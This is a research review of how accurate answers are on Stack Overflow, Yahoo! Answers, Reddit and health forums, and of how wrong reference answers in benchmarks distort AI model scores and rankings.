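A HealthBench score of 0.60 doesn't show whether someone would do better asking the model or posting on r/AskDocs. To find out, researchers would have to grade forum replies with the same rubric, as OpenAI did with physicians' replies. HealthBench has no forum replies to grade, because its conversations never appeared on a forum. UQ has none either, because Nie and colleagues chose questions that nobody had answered.

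Researchers who want this comparison need questions that forum members did answer, which brings the community answers back as the comparator.

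## How accurate answers on general and programming sites are

How much reference errors matter depends partly on how common they are. Researchers have graded community answers since at least 2008, but few checked whether each answer was true. On general sites they mostly rated quality, and on programming sites they looked for particular faults, such as outdated or insecure code.

### General sites

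In *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (2008), Harper, Raban and colleagues put 126 questions to several services and had a panel judge the answers. Google Answers, where askers paid for each answer, usually did better than the free sites, and answers costing $10 or more were the best. At $3, Google Answers did no better than Yahoo! Answers, a free site where anyone could reply. Yahoo! Answers also outperformed library reference services, which Harper and colleagues attributed to the size of its community.

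A second experiment casts doubt on whether paying more gets better answers. Chen, Ho and Kim (2008), in *Knowledge Market Design*, posted real reference questions to Google Answers at different prices. Higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones, while people with a higher reputation on the site gave significantly better answers. The expensive answers in Harper's study were also long, with many links, so its judges may have rated them highly partly because of their length.

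*Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites* (Shachaf, 2010) came closer to measuring accuracy. The study covered 1,522 questions and all their replies from Yahoo! Answers, Wiki Answers, Askville and the Wikipedia Reference Desk, where volunteers answer factual queries. The most popular site, presumably Yahoo! Answers, gave the least accurate, complete and verifiable information. Shachaf also cites earlier work that found the Reference Desk's answers as good as librarians'. Unpaid answers can therefore be good, but a site's popularity is a poor guide to their quality.

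In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Answers in Yahoo! Answers*, Chua and Banerjee compared answers to different types of question. They posted 600 questions between July 2011 and April 2012, and 464 of them received a total of 1,459 answers within four days. Three information science graduates rated the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the answerers' reputations. Answers to factual questions had the highest average rating, 3.92, and answers to questions with several connected parts had the lowest.

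A rating of 3.92 averages three scores, one of which is for emotional qualities such as gratitude and empathy, so it doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were right. A correct answer of "Brazil" to a question about where a World Cup took place could score well on content but badly on warmth.

These studies are also old and narrow. In *So Fast so Good*, Chua and Banerjee complain that most research on such sites looks only at Yahoo! Answers, which has since closed. None of the studies above covers r/explainlikeimfive, so they give no error rate for the ELI5 dataset.

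### Outdated answers on Stack Overflow

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched the site's data from August 2017 for comments containing "obsolete", "outdated", "deprecated" or "out of date". They found 52,177 answers with such comments, of which 44.1% were accepted answers. They checked 669 of the answers by hand and found that 75% were obsolete.

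The complaint came within 24 hours of posting for 58.4% of the 52,177 answers, which suggests that more than half were already obsolete when posted. In one case, an answer recommended a component of Microsoft's .NET software, and three minutes later another user commented that it was obsolete and named a replacement. The 58.4% is a share of the answers that drew complaints, not of all answers. It may be too high even for obsolete answers, because a new answer probably gets closer attention on its first day than years later, and the count leaves out answers that went out of date without anyone noticing.

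Complaints about obsolete answers often led to no change. In a hand-checked sample of 669 obsolete answers, users updated 20.5% and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. When users did respond, they took 118 days on average.

Stack Overflow had about 23 million answers at the time, so users had flagged only about 0.2% of them. Even for Node.js, the worst-affected topic, they had flagged only 0.36%. A more systematic check covered 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, a numbered document that often defines an internet standard. Half of them, 10,793, cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced, and users had updated only 611 of these. RFCs are not a typical topic, but the contrast suggests that users report only a small part of the problem.

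Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers in their sample still worked for people with older software. If a test question doesn't say which version the asker has, a grader could mark a model down for giving the current method.

Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018), in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, looked for outdated code by comparing 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with code in 111 open-source projects. They traced 153 of them to specific projects. The projects had since changed the code in 100 of these, and ten of the outdated snippets had bugs. One, posted in 2009, converts file sizes into a readable form. The Hadoop project rewrote the original in 2013 because it could go wrong when several parts of a program ran it at once, but the copy on Stack Overflow stayed the same.

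They also surveyed 87 people who had copied code from the site. Of these, 57 had run into problems: 40 found code that didn't fit their task, 39 found outdated code and 28 found incorrect solutions. These are counts of people, so they don't show what share of answers is faulty. Of the 57, 36 said they never report problems, which helps explain why so few answers get flagged.

### Insecure code

Security is easier to grade than general quality because experts can list practices that attackers are known to exploit. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, used such a list to label Java code by hand and found insecure code in 644 of 1,429 answers (45%).

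The rate varied widely by topic. It was 70% for SSL/TLS, which protects connections between computers, 48% for random numbers, and 46% for symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key. It was 29% for hashing, which turns data such as passwords into fixed-length codes, and 6% for asymmetric encryption, which uses a public and a private key.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues kept only code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form, so their sample was not random. People view such answers more often, so the 45% may better describe what programmers read than what the site contains. Some of the advice was also reasonable when people posted it, because its weaknesses were discovered later. But the number of answers recommending the hash function MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after attackers exploited a weakness in it.

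Insecure answers from Stack Overflow have spread into real software. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues searched 1,305,820 Android apps for 1,161 insecure snippets from the site. Chen, Fischer and colleagues report that 196,403 of the apps, or 15%, contained such code. This figure doesn't show how common insecure answers are on the site, since a few popular snippets could account for most of the affected apps.

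*Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) used an automated tool to compare Stack Overflow posts with the usual ways of calling APIs in over 380,000 Java projects on GitHub. It flagged about 31% of 217,818 posts for possible mistakes that could crash a program or waste its resources. Some of these are probably harmless, because people often leave error handling out of a short example to keep it readable.

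More recent measurements suggest that error rates change over time, and not always in the same direction. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier studies on newer data.

- For Python, the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% in 2018 data to 2.2% in 2022 data. The share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. The method gave the original results on the old data, so a change of method doesn't explain the drop. However, the number of snippets more than halved while the number of answers rose, so the two samples may not be fully comparable.
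- For C and C++, the share of longer snippets with a weakness in at least one version rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the scanning program, which may simply detect more.
- For Java, two studies of encryption code gave much the same results on data from September 2023 as they had originally.

Another of the six studies shows why automatic error rates need checking. Its program, DICOS, looks for insecure code by examining how answers changed over time, and its developers reported that 91% of the posts it flagged were insecure. When Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 flagged posts from newer data by hand, only 194 (11%) were insecure. They attribute the drop to changes in the site's code, though they also had to fix bugs in DICOS and could not reproduce the original number of insecure posts.

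### Why votes and acceptance miss errors

In *Predictors of high-quality answers*, John, Goh and Chua found that positive votes were strongly associated with high-quality answers on Yahoo! Answers.

Votes and acceptance are much less useful for finding insecure code. In Chen, Fischer and colleagues' sample, insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones an average of 5. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), so a few very popular insecure answers probably raised the average. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same rate as in the whole sample. Even among answers from users with very high reputations, 34% were insecure. Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues likewise found that accepted and upvoted posts did not necessarily use APIs more reliably.

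This is probably because voters reward what they can see. They can tell whether an answer is clear and complete, and often whether the code runs, but few will test whether an attacker could break it. Several features of voting add to the problem.

**Early answers have a head start.** Suppose 2% of readers upvote the first answer to a question, and 3% would upvote a better one that arrives after 10,000 people have read the page. The first answer already has 200 votes. Even if every later visitor reads both, the better answer closes the gap by only one vote per 100 readers, so it needs another 20,000 readers to catch up. In practice it may need more, because Stack Overflow normally lists the highest-scoring answers first and some visitors don't read past the top.

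**Visible scores influence later voters.** In an experiment reported in *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments on a social news site an artificial upvote or downvote. The upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely, which would raise a 5% chance of an upvote to 6.6%, and increased final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct the artificial downvotes, so the upvotes had a more lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the influence of early votes "path dependence", meaning that a final score depends partly on how the first votes happened to go.

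An effect of that size could easily decide which of two answers with about ten votes each gets more votes, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 50 votes and ten. The effect also varied by topic, and it may be weaker on Stack Overflow, where readers can try the code themselves.

**Askers accept answers that worked for them.** A programmer whose app can't connect to a server may find an answer with code that makes the app trust every security certificate. The code removes the error, so the programmer accepts the answer, but the app no longer checks that it is connected to the right server. Chen, Fischer and colleagues found 32 answers with nearly the same code for this, and askers had accepted 13 of them. Only one of the 32 included a warning against using the code in a finished product, six others had a comment about the danger, and 25 had no warning.

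**Old answers keep their votes.** In 2011, an asker accepted an answer that recommended DES, an insecure encryption method. Other users pointed out the problem in comments, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013, but the first answer kept the votes it already had.

Edits could fix such answers, but they are rare. *Towards Better Answers* (Mai, Gao et al., 2024) cites an earlier finding that only 4.6% of answers receive an edit after a comment. It also describes an answer from August 2014 whose code could run forever. Nobody pointed out the bug until July 2015, after thousands of visits. The 4.6% figure makes neglect look more common than it is, because many comments don't ask for a change. *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy et al., 2026) cites a more relevant finding, that about a third of the comments that call for an improvement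 go unaddressed.

### Error rates by site and question type

The table collects the main results. Apart from Yahoo! Answers, every row is about Stack Overflow.

| Site or type of question | What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers, factual questions | average quality rating | 3.92 out of 5 | Chua and Banerjee |
| All topics | answers with a comment suggesting they were obsolete | about 0.2% | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
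| Answers mentioning an RFC | answers citing a replaced RFC | 50% | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| Java, calls to APIs | posts with possible misuse | 31% | Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues |
| Java, all security topics | answers with insecure code | 45% | Chen, Fischer and colleagues |
| Java, SSL/TLS | answers with insecure code | 70% | Chen, Fischer and colleagues |
| Java, asymmetric encryption | answers with insecure code | 6% | Chen, Fischer and colleagues |
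| Python, 2018 and 2022 data | accepted answers with insecure code | 9.8%, then 2.2% | Jallow and Bugiel |
| C and C++, 2018 and 2022 data | snippets with a detected weakness | 1.6%, then 3.2% | Jallow and Bugiel |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless, mainly because the researchers counted different things. An answer can be insecure and still run, or outdated and still correct for an older version. Under a strict enough definition, almost every answer is faulty. Jallow and Bugiel describe a study in which all 336,643 JavaScript snippets from accepted answers failed an automatic code check. Most of the violations were matters of style, and 45.5% of the snippets broke no rule but failed because the checker couldn't read them as complete code.

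The samples differ too. Some researchers counted answers and others counted snippets, and several chose topics where they expected problems. The 45% for Java security depends on the mix of topics, because SSL/TLS made up about a third of that sample and a larger share would have raised the overall rate.

An error rate of 0.2% would mean that about two of StackEval's 925 reference answers are wrong, while a rate of 45% would mean about 416 are. Neither figure is a sensible estimate, because StackEval covers many topics besides security and its builders reviewed the answers by hand. To get a better estimate, an evaluator would have to decide whether working but insecure or outdated code counts as an error, then audit a random sample of the references.

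## How accurate answers on health forums are

Published results on the accuracy of health forums range from excellent to poor, even though these forums should be easier to study than general sites because graders can check answers against clinical guidelines. Clinicians who read thousands of messages on a breast cancer mailing list found false or misleading statements in 0.2% of them, while nurses and librarians rated 46% of a set of health answers on Yahoo! Answers as poor quality. Most of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose and graded the answers.

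### Yahoo! Answers and a diabetes forum

In *Quality of health answers in social Q&A* (2012), 40 librarians, 40 nurses and 40 users of Yahoo! Answers rated 400 health answers from the site. They used a five-point scale for ten criteria, including accuracy, completeness, source credibility and politeness. The librarians' and nurses' ratings did not differ significantly, but both groups rated the answers lower than the users did on most criteria. Users of such a site are therefore likely to approve of some answers that a professional would rate lower.

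Chu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites*, had registered nurses and library professionals judge 238 answers from Yahoo! Answers, 126 in English and 112 in Chinese. They found 46% of the answers to be poor, but these were not necessarily wrong, because accuracy was only one of eight criteria. Others included readability, verifiability and freedom from advertising, so a correct answer could lose marks for citing no source.

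Professionals chose the same best answer as users for only 60% of questions. How bad this is depends on the number of answers per question, because random choice would match the professionals half the time with two answers and a fifth of the time with five. Either way, a test that used users' choices as reference answers would differ from the professionals' choice on about four questions in ten. Chu and colleagues think part of the problem is that answers mix medical information with social support, and they warn that presenting support as medical fact can be dangerous.

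Kanthawala, Vermeesch and colleagues (2016), in *Answers to Health Questions*, took 60 questions from WebMD's diabetes community. Twenty were about facts, 20 about what to do, and 20 about other people's experiences or opinions. A nurse practitioner judged all 219 replies, along with the first three Google results for each question.

| Type of question | Forum replies judged clinically valid | Google results judged clinically valid |
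|---|---|---|
| Facts | 37 of 66 (56%) | 37 of 57 (65%) |
| What to do | 31 of 49 (63%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Experiences and opinions | 47 of 104 (45%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| All | 115 of 219 (53%) | 90 of 177 (51%) |

"Clinically valid" mainly meant accurate, but the nurse practitioner also considered safety and how easy the information was to understand. Some replies offered only encouragement and contained nothing to verify, so the 47% not judged valid were not all false. The forum was no worse overall than a web search, and its replies answered the question more often (58% against 28%). These results support comparing AI answers with forum answers, but not treating the forum answers as correct.

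### Parenting forums

In *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, health sciences librarian Farrell (2018) checked advice from two parenting sites against four reference works that summarise medical evidence. Farrell collected six months of questions that had at least one answer.

| | BabyCenter | What to Expect |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to health questions | 113 | 650 |
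| Replies that gave advice | 74 | 337 |
| Advice the evidence fully or partly supported | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| Advice the evidence fully or partly refuted | 16.2% | 6.3% |
| Advice with no evidence either way | 23% | 25% |

Farrell did not grade the remaining advice, which covered topics such as vaccination and sleep. Much of the advice that had no evidence for or against it recommended natural remedies.

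The results varied by ailment. The evidence supported 90% of the advice about colds and congestion and refuted 5%. For constipation, diarrhoea and similar complaints, it supported 66% and refuted 16%. For rashes, it supported only 55% but refuted none. For reflux, gas and vomiting, Farrell found no evidence for or against 37 of 47 pieces of advice.

Farrell concludes that these forums are not a major concern for the spread of misinformation, but the error rate depends on which replies are counted. On What to Expect, advice that the evidence refuted makes up 3% of all replies to health questions, 6% of replies that gave advice, and 12% of the advice that the evidence could either support or refute. On BabyCenter, the figures are 11%, 16% and 23%. Someone building a test of AI would presumably discard replies that only offer sympathy, so the lowest figures, which include them, are the least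 relevant.

One person did all the grading, and Farrell acknowledges that a physician's help might have been useful. Nurses and librarians gave similar ratings to answers on Yahoo! Answers, which is mildly reassuring, but groups with similar average ratings can still disagree about individual answers.

### Skin complaints on Reddit

Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied 300 posts in which people showed a photo of their skin and asked what was wrong. Half came from r/SkinCareAddiction and half from r/DermatologyQuestions. Three board-certified dermatologists gave their own diagnosis for each post, then rated the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis.

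On five-point scales, these comments averaged 3.28 for accuracy and 3.30 for appropriateness. They averaged 2.33 for being misleading or potentially dangerous, where 5 is the worst score. In 31% of the posts, the comment's diagnosis matched none of the dermatologists' diagnoses.

But the three dermatologists agreed on only 157 of the 300 posts (52.3%), even though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than 31%. Some comments matched one dermatologist whose diagnosis the other two rejected, and at least some of those comments must have been wrong. The dermatologists had also seen each comment before making their own diagnosis, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. But a comment that matched none of their diagnoses could still have been right, especially where they disagreed.

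Poor photos and short histories probably explain much of the disagreement. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues cite a study in which five dermatologists, working from photos and notes from a referring clinician, agreed on 79% of cases. In another such study, agreement among three dermatologists ranged from 44% to 70%. Even good photos have limits. In a third study, remote diagnoses matched in-person ones only about three-quarters of the time. The dermatologists who reviewed the Reddit posts recommended an in-person visit to a dermatologist in 88.6% of their reviews.

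An expert audit would not always yield a reference diagnosis. For 143 of the 300 posts, three qualified people did not agree on one. An evaluator could keep those posts by grading something else, such as whether the answer tells the person to see a doctor.

Clinicians disagree about text as well as photos. In Kanthawala and colleagues' study, a second clinician, a registered nurse on a nursing faculty, judged the replies and search results for 15 of the 60 diabetes questions. The two clinicians' kappa was between 0.46 and 0.52, depending on the type of question, well below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement. All the questions were under 200 characters, which leaves little room for a person's medical history. Missing context also made disagreement more likely in HealthBench.

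### Evidence that forums do well

In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) asked eight doctors and nine people without medical training to rate whole discussions. The nine were either from diabetes support groups or parents of young children. The 25 threads were about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox, and came from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient.

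Assessors rated each thread from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on each of accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately, and how useful the asker would find the replies. The total score could range from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). Of the 78 complete assessments, 25 scored between 5 and 10, 38 between 11 and 15, 12 between 16 and 20, and three above 20.

Cole and colleagues count total scores of 15 or less as high or reasonably high quality, which covers 81% of the assessments. But 15 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of these threads were mediocre. The sample was also small, and one retired GP supplied 25 of the 79 assessments. Still, assessors rated a thread somewhat or very inaccurate in only 11 of the 79 assessments (14%), and the doctors did so about as often as the laypeople.

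The most favourable result comes from the breast cancer mailing list. *Accuracy and self correction of information* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) reviewed all 4,600 messages that members sent between 1 January and 23 April 2005. A general practitioner flagged 32 statements as possibly false or misleading. A general internist and a breast cancer surgeon then checked these against the medical literature, and all three doctors agreed that ten were false or misleading. Other members had corrected seven of the ten, in about four and a half hours on average.

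Several choices kept that number low. The reviewers did not count omissions, questions or anything phrased as an opinion, so "I believe this herb shrinks tumours" would not have counted. The two specialists saw only what the general practitioner had flagged, so they could not catch anything missed in the first reading. Many of the 4,600 messages probably made no medical claim. If only one message in ten made one, the error rate among those would have been 2.2%.

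In *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list* (2006), Dhatariya, a consultant endocrinologist, objected that breast cancer is common and gets a lot of media attention. Dhatariya reported seeing far more ignorance about rarer conditions, though only from personal experience. Esquivel and colleagues themselves cite a study of a mailing list on painful hand and arm conditions, where members rarely questioned each other's conclusions. They also cite a study that found about 6% of messages on an epilepsy forum to be objectively inaccurate.

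More recent studies of Reddit are also fairly positive. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* (2024) found no obvious misinformation in posts or comments about brain and spine surgery in children. This counts somewhat against Dhatariya's objection, but looking for obvious misinformation is less demanding than checking every claim.

*Are Reddit Users Giving Evidence-Based Advice?* (Takizawa, Abedin et al., 2026) compared top-ranked advice on r/mentalhealth with clinical guidelines from Britain, Australia and the World Health Organization. Of 1,065 posts about depression or anxiety, 327 anxiety posts and 243 depression posts had advice that recommended some action, and most of that advice agreed with the guidelines. The most common recommendation was to seek professional help, which is hard to get wrong. Advice departed from the guidelines more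 often in crises and conflicts with other people, where mistakes may also matter more.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the studies that give a comparable percentage.

| Forum | What the graders assessed | Unfavourable result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | answers, on eight criteria | 46% poor | Chu and colleagues |
| WebMD diabetes community | replies, mainly for accuracy | 47% not clinically valid | Kanthawala and colleagues |
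| Two skin forums on Reddit | top comment's diagnosis | 31% matched no dermatologist | Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues |
| BabyCenter | advice, against medical evidence | 16% refuted | Farrell |
| What to Expect | advice, against medical evidence | 6% refuted | Farrell |
| Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient | whole threads | 14% of assessments called them inaccurate | Cole and colleagues |
| Breast cancer mailing list | false or misleading statements | 0.2% of messages | Esquivel and colleagues |

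There is no agreed way to measure accuracy. *Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)* (2025), a review of cancer information on sites such as YouTube, found that most studies did not use a standardised tool to measure it. Apart from that, five differences between the studies seem to matter most.

A thread can contain bad advice and still leave its readers well informed. One mother on Mumsnet asked whether to expose her five-month-old to chickenpox to get it out of the way. Some parents saw little harm in it, but several others told her not to. She concluded that the ideal age to catch it was between two and six. Farrell likewise found that on most topics where someone gave refuted advice, someone else gave supported advice. *Managing the Personal Side of Health* (2011) describes how patients on message boards rebut each other, say where their information comes from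 and warn that experiences differ.

Studies of single answers are less favourable, and they are more relevant to grading AI against forum answers because a reference answer is usually a single reply without the discussion around it.

In Cole and colleagues' study, assessors judged a thread incomplete in 18 of 79 assessments (23%) and inaccurate in 11. In one thread, someone with HIV asked how others dealt with depression. A GP gave the replies a middling 3 for accuracy but the worst possible mark for completeness, because none suggested professional help.

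The pattern is clearer on Hyperreal, a Polish forum for people who use drugs. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, Siuda and Matuszewski (2026) had four psychiatrists rate 25 posts from 1 to 5 (best). The posts averaged 3.55 for agreement with medical evidence, but only 1.99 for explaining differences in dosage and 1.95 for encouraging people to consult a specialist. The researchers picked the posts for variety, so these averages may not hold for the whole forum. Still, they suggest that a grader who looks only for false statements would miss the forum's main weakness.

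Assessors rated chickenpox threads inaccurate in eight of 38 assessments, compared with three of 41 for HIV and diabetes threads. The chickenpox threads included arguments about vaccination and herbal remedies. People with a long-term illness such as diabetes also have years to learn about it, while a parent may deal with chickenpox only once or twice.

"Is this chickenpox?", asked with a photo of some spots, is harder to answer than whether a particular drug is a form of insulin. The question leaves out details a doctor would ask about, such as fever, other illnesses and when the spots appeared. Seven people assessed this thread, and their total scores ranged from 10 to 23 on the 25-point scale.

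In *Evaluating the quality of social media content* (2026), posts about liver disease by healthcare professionals earned 78% of the available marks for accuracy, compared with 55% for posts by laypeople and 51% for those by practitioners of alternative medicine. These were social media posts, not replies to questions, but a similar gap on forums would not be surprising.

Most forum answers come from people with no confirmed qualifications. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 528,383 comments on r/medical_advice in *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*. Users labelled as medical professionals, a group that includes students, wrote roughly a tenth of the comments. Nurses wrote more than half of that tenth, and physicians wrote 11,204 comments, or about 2% of the total. Zhao and colleagues did not grade the advice.

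### Sites where only doctors answer

A test builder who wants to avoid answers from laypeople could use a site where physicians answer questions for free. *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services* (Cohen, Elhadad and Birk, 2013) compared four such sites: WebMD in the United States, NetDoctor in Britain, AskTheDoctor in Canada and BeOK in Israel. It measured the speed, length and style of the answers but not their accuracy.

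The doctors' answers were often very short. BeOK's averaged 35 words, with a median of 15, while NetDoctor's averaged 190. Hebrew needs fewer words than English, but that explains only a small part of the difference. When a pregnant woman on BeOK asked about a scan result slightly above the normal range, the doctor replied that the report was normal and the finding "totally meaningless". That reply, if correct, may have been all she needed, but it would be a poor reference answer because it gives a grader almost nothing to compare a fuller answer with.

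Three physicians wrote 51% of the answers on WebMD in 2010. If one of them had an outdated view of a treatment, the same error could recur throughout a test built from the site, and adding more questions would not average it out.

Answers from people with credentials can also be poor. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors rated physician-tagged Reddit replies alongside AI answers and gave the Reddit replies many negative marks.

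### Inaccuracy and harm

An inaccurate answer harms someone only if they believe it, act on it and are worse off as a result. Graders think such harm is much less common than inaccuracy. In Cole and colleagues' study, assessors called a thread inaccurate in 11 of the 79 assessments, but in only three did they say that it might lead someone to put their health at risk. Other assessors of the same thread disagreed each time. Esquivel and colleagues thought that most of the ten false or misleading statements on the breast cancer list were unlikely to cause harm.

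Askers' later actions provide a little direct evidence of the replies' effects. Four of the seven assessors called the replies to the chickenpox photo inaccurate, and one thought they could endanger the child. But some replies also recommended seeing a doctor, and the parent later reported doing so.

None of these studies tracked patients' health afterward. Cole and colleagues note that systematic reviews have found few documented cases of harm from poor health information online. This is somewhat reassuring, but such harm is hard to document. Someone who delays treatment because of a forum post may never mention the post to a doctor, and people who are seriously harmed may not return to the forum to report it.

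Accurate answers can do harm too. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance about their fears, and repeatedly getting it can keep the disorder going, even if every reply is true. Sun et al. (2025) studied reassurance-seeking on a Reddit forum for the disorder and call for interviews with users to learn more about the harms and benefits of such forums.

A grader can also penalise the safest answer. One person in the WebMD community, who had blurred vision, asked how to bring down a blood sugar reading of 490, which is dangerously high. A reply advised washing their hands, testing again, and calling emergency services if the result was still as high. The nurse practitioner marked this as clinically valid but not clinically relevant because it did not explain how to get rid of the blurred vision, though the advice was probably the most useful thing for someone in that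 position to read.

An evaluator therefore needs to decide whether to measure accuracy or safety. A wrong reference answer is a problem for scoring a model's accuracy even if no forum reader would have acted on it. A single reply that leaves out an urgent warning may matter more for safety than several harmless mistakes.

### AI-written answers on forums

Most of these studies used answers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so people almost certainly wrote them. Newer forum answers may come from AI, either pasted in by members or generated by Reddit's own feature, Reddit Answers. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reports that a moderator warned users about the feature after it gave dangerous health advice. Reddit responded by changing where the feature appears, but the moderators of a family medicine subreddit still told members to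 disregard all its answers.

None of the studies above measured how many forum replies AI now writes or how accurate those replies are. If AI writes a large share of them, a comparison between a model and recent "human" answers may partly compare one model with another. Using only answers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would largely avoid this, but some of their medical advice will be out of date.

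## How wrong reference answers change model scores and rankings

How much wrong reference answers distort a model's score depends on how many there are and how often the model repeats their mistakes.

### How a better model can score lower

Suppose 20 of a test's 100 reference answers are wrong. Models A and B both answer 95% of the other 80 questions correctly. On the 20 questions with wrong references, A is again right 95% of the time and never repeats the reference's mistake. B is right 45% of the time and repeats the mistake 50% of the time.

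| Answers per 100 questions | Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the reference is right | pass | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong, and the reference is right | fail | 4 | 4 |
| Right, but the reference is wrong | fail | 19 | 9 |
| Repeats the reference's mistake | pass | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong in a different way from the reference | fail | 1 | 1 |
| True accuracy | | 95% | 85% |
| Score | | 76% | 86% |

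A is ten points more accurate than B but scores ten points lower. Of A's 24 answers marked wrong, 20 are to questions with wrong references, and 19 of those 20 answers are correct.

Let e be the share of references that are wrong. Among those questions, let h be the share that a model answers correctly and m the share on which it repeats the reference's mistake. The model's score then differs from its true accuracy by

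e(m − h).

The flawed references lower A's score by 19 points and raise B's by 1 point. B's score is nearly right only because its undeserved passes roughly cancel out its undeserved failures. A statistical correction that assumed the same error rates for both models would fail, since grading against these references passes two thirds of B's wrong answers and none of A's.

A model that never repeats the reference answers' mistakes can't score above 80% on this test. Any higher score, such as model B's, must include credit for wrong answers.

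A and B are equally good on the questions with correct references, so even a small difference in m would decide their order. If A also leads by d on those questions, B comes out ahead only if its m exceeds A's by more than

(1 − e)d / e.

If one model leads by 5 percentage points on questions with correct references, the other must lead by 20 points on questions with wrong references to cancel that lead when 20% of the references are wrong, and by 95 points when 5% are. A low error rate is therefore unlikely to reverse a clear lead, though it can easily reverse a narrow one.

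Wrong references also account for a larger share of a model's apparent failures as it improves. If 20% of references are wrong, and a model is equally accurate on all questions and never gives the same wrong answer as the reference, that share rises from a third at 50% accuracy to five sixths at 95%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a similar trend among 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Mislabelled images accounted for 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, a 2012 model, and 42% of those of the most accurate classifier.

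### Whether models repeat the mistakes

Language models train on web text, including forum posts, so they may have learned a forum's mistakes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching such text, found questions from many AI tests in it. Some were there because the tests' builders had taken them from the internet. Most of the matches included both the question and the answer, word for word.

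A model can also learn a forum's usual answer without having seen the test question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) checked 300 validation questions from the Reddit dataset ELI5 and found that at least 81% had a paraphrase in the training data, because Reddit users keep asking the same things. If the usual reply is a myth, a model trained on the older threads could repeat it and match the reference. But Krishna and colleagues did not check whether the replies were true, and their model scored hardly any better on the questions with a paraphrase than on the others.

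There is good evidence from outside online forums that models learn mistakes from their training data. Philippov and colleagues had recent language models relabel the training examples for three older programs that identify which sense of a word is meant. Retraining the programs on the new labels, with no other change, raised their scores by several points on tests with unchanged labels.

Image classifiers repeat wrong labels about as often as model B does. By Guo's figures, a typical ImageNet classifier repeats the wrong label for about 47% of the mislabelled images. Chance can't explain this, since there are 1,000 labels to choose from. But some of these images probably look like the wrong label and would mislead even a classifier trained on perfect data.

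Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, tested AI agents that turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. In several reference queries, the human annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT, so the queries counted duplicates. The agent SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake on two of these questions and was marked correct, while the agent CHESS answered both correctly and was marked wrong. After Jin and Zhu fixed the references, CHESS passed both questions and SFT CodeS-15B failed them.

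Models seem to differ in how often they agree with wrong reference answers. Land and Bikel studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that it had been trained on the test data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the test.

Some evidence points the other way. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts in 400 trivia answers from five older AI systems. They estimate that only about 4% of the answers marked correct against the references were wrong, while about 30% of those marked incorrect were right. However, these estimates don't show how often the systems repeated the mistake when a reference was wrong.

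None of these studies tested models on questions where experts had found the forum's answer to be wrong. An evaluator could start with the hundreds of Stack Overflow answers that researchers have confirmed as obsolete, ask several models the original questions, and count how often each one recommends the obsolete method.

### What an LLM judge does with a wrong reference

An LLM judge might notice that a reference is wrong and still mark a correct answer as correct. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. Five models marked the same GPT-3.5 answers in three ways: without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, had made the false solutions through changes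 such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

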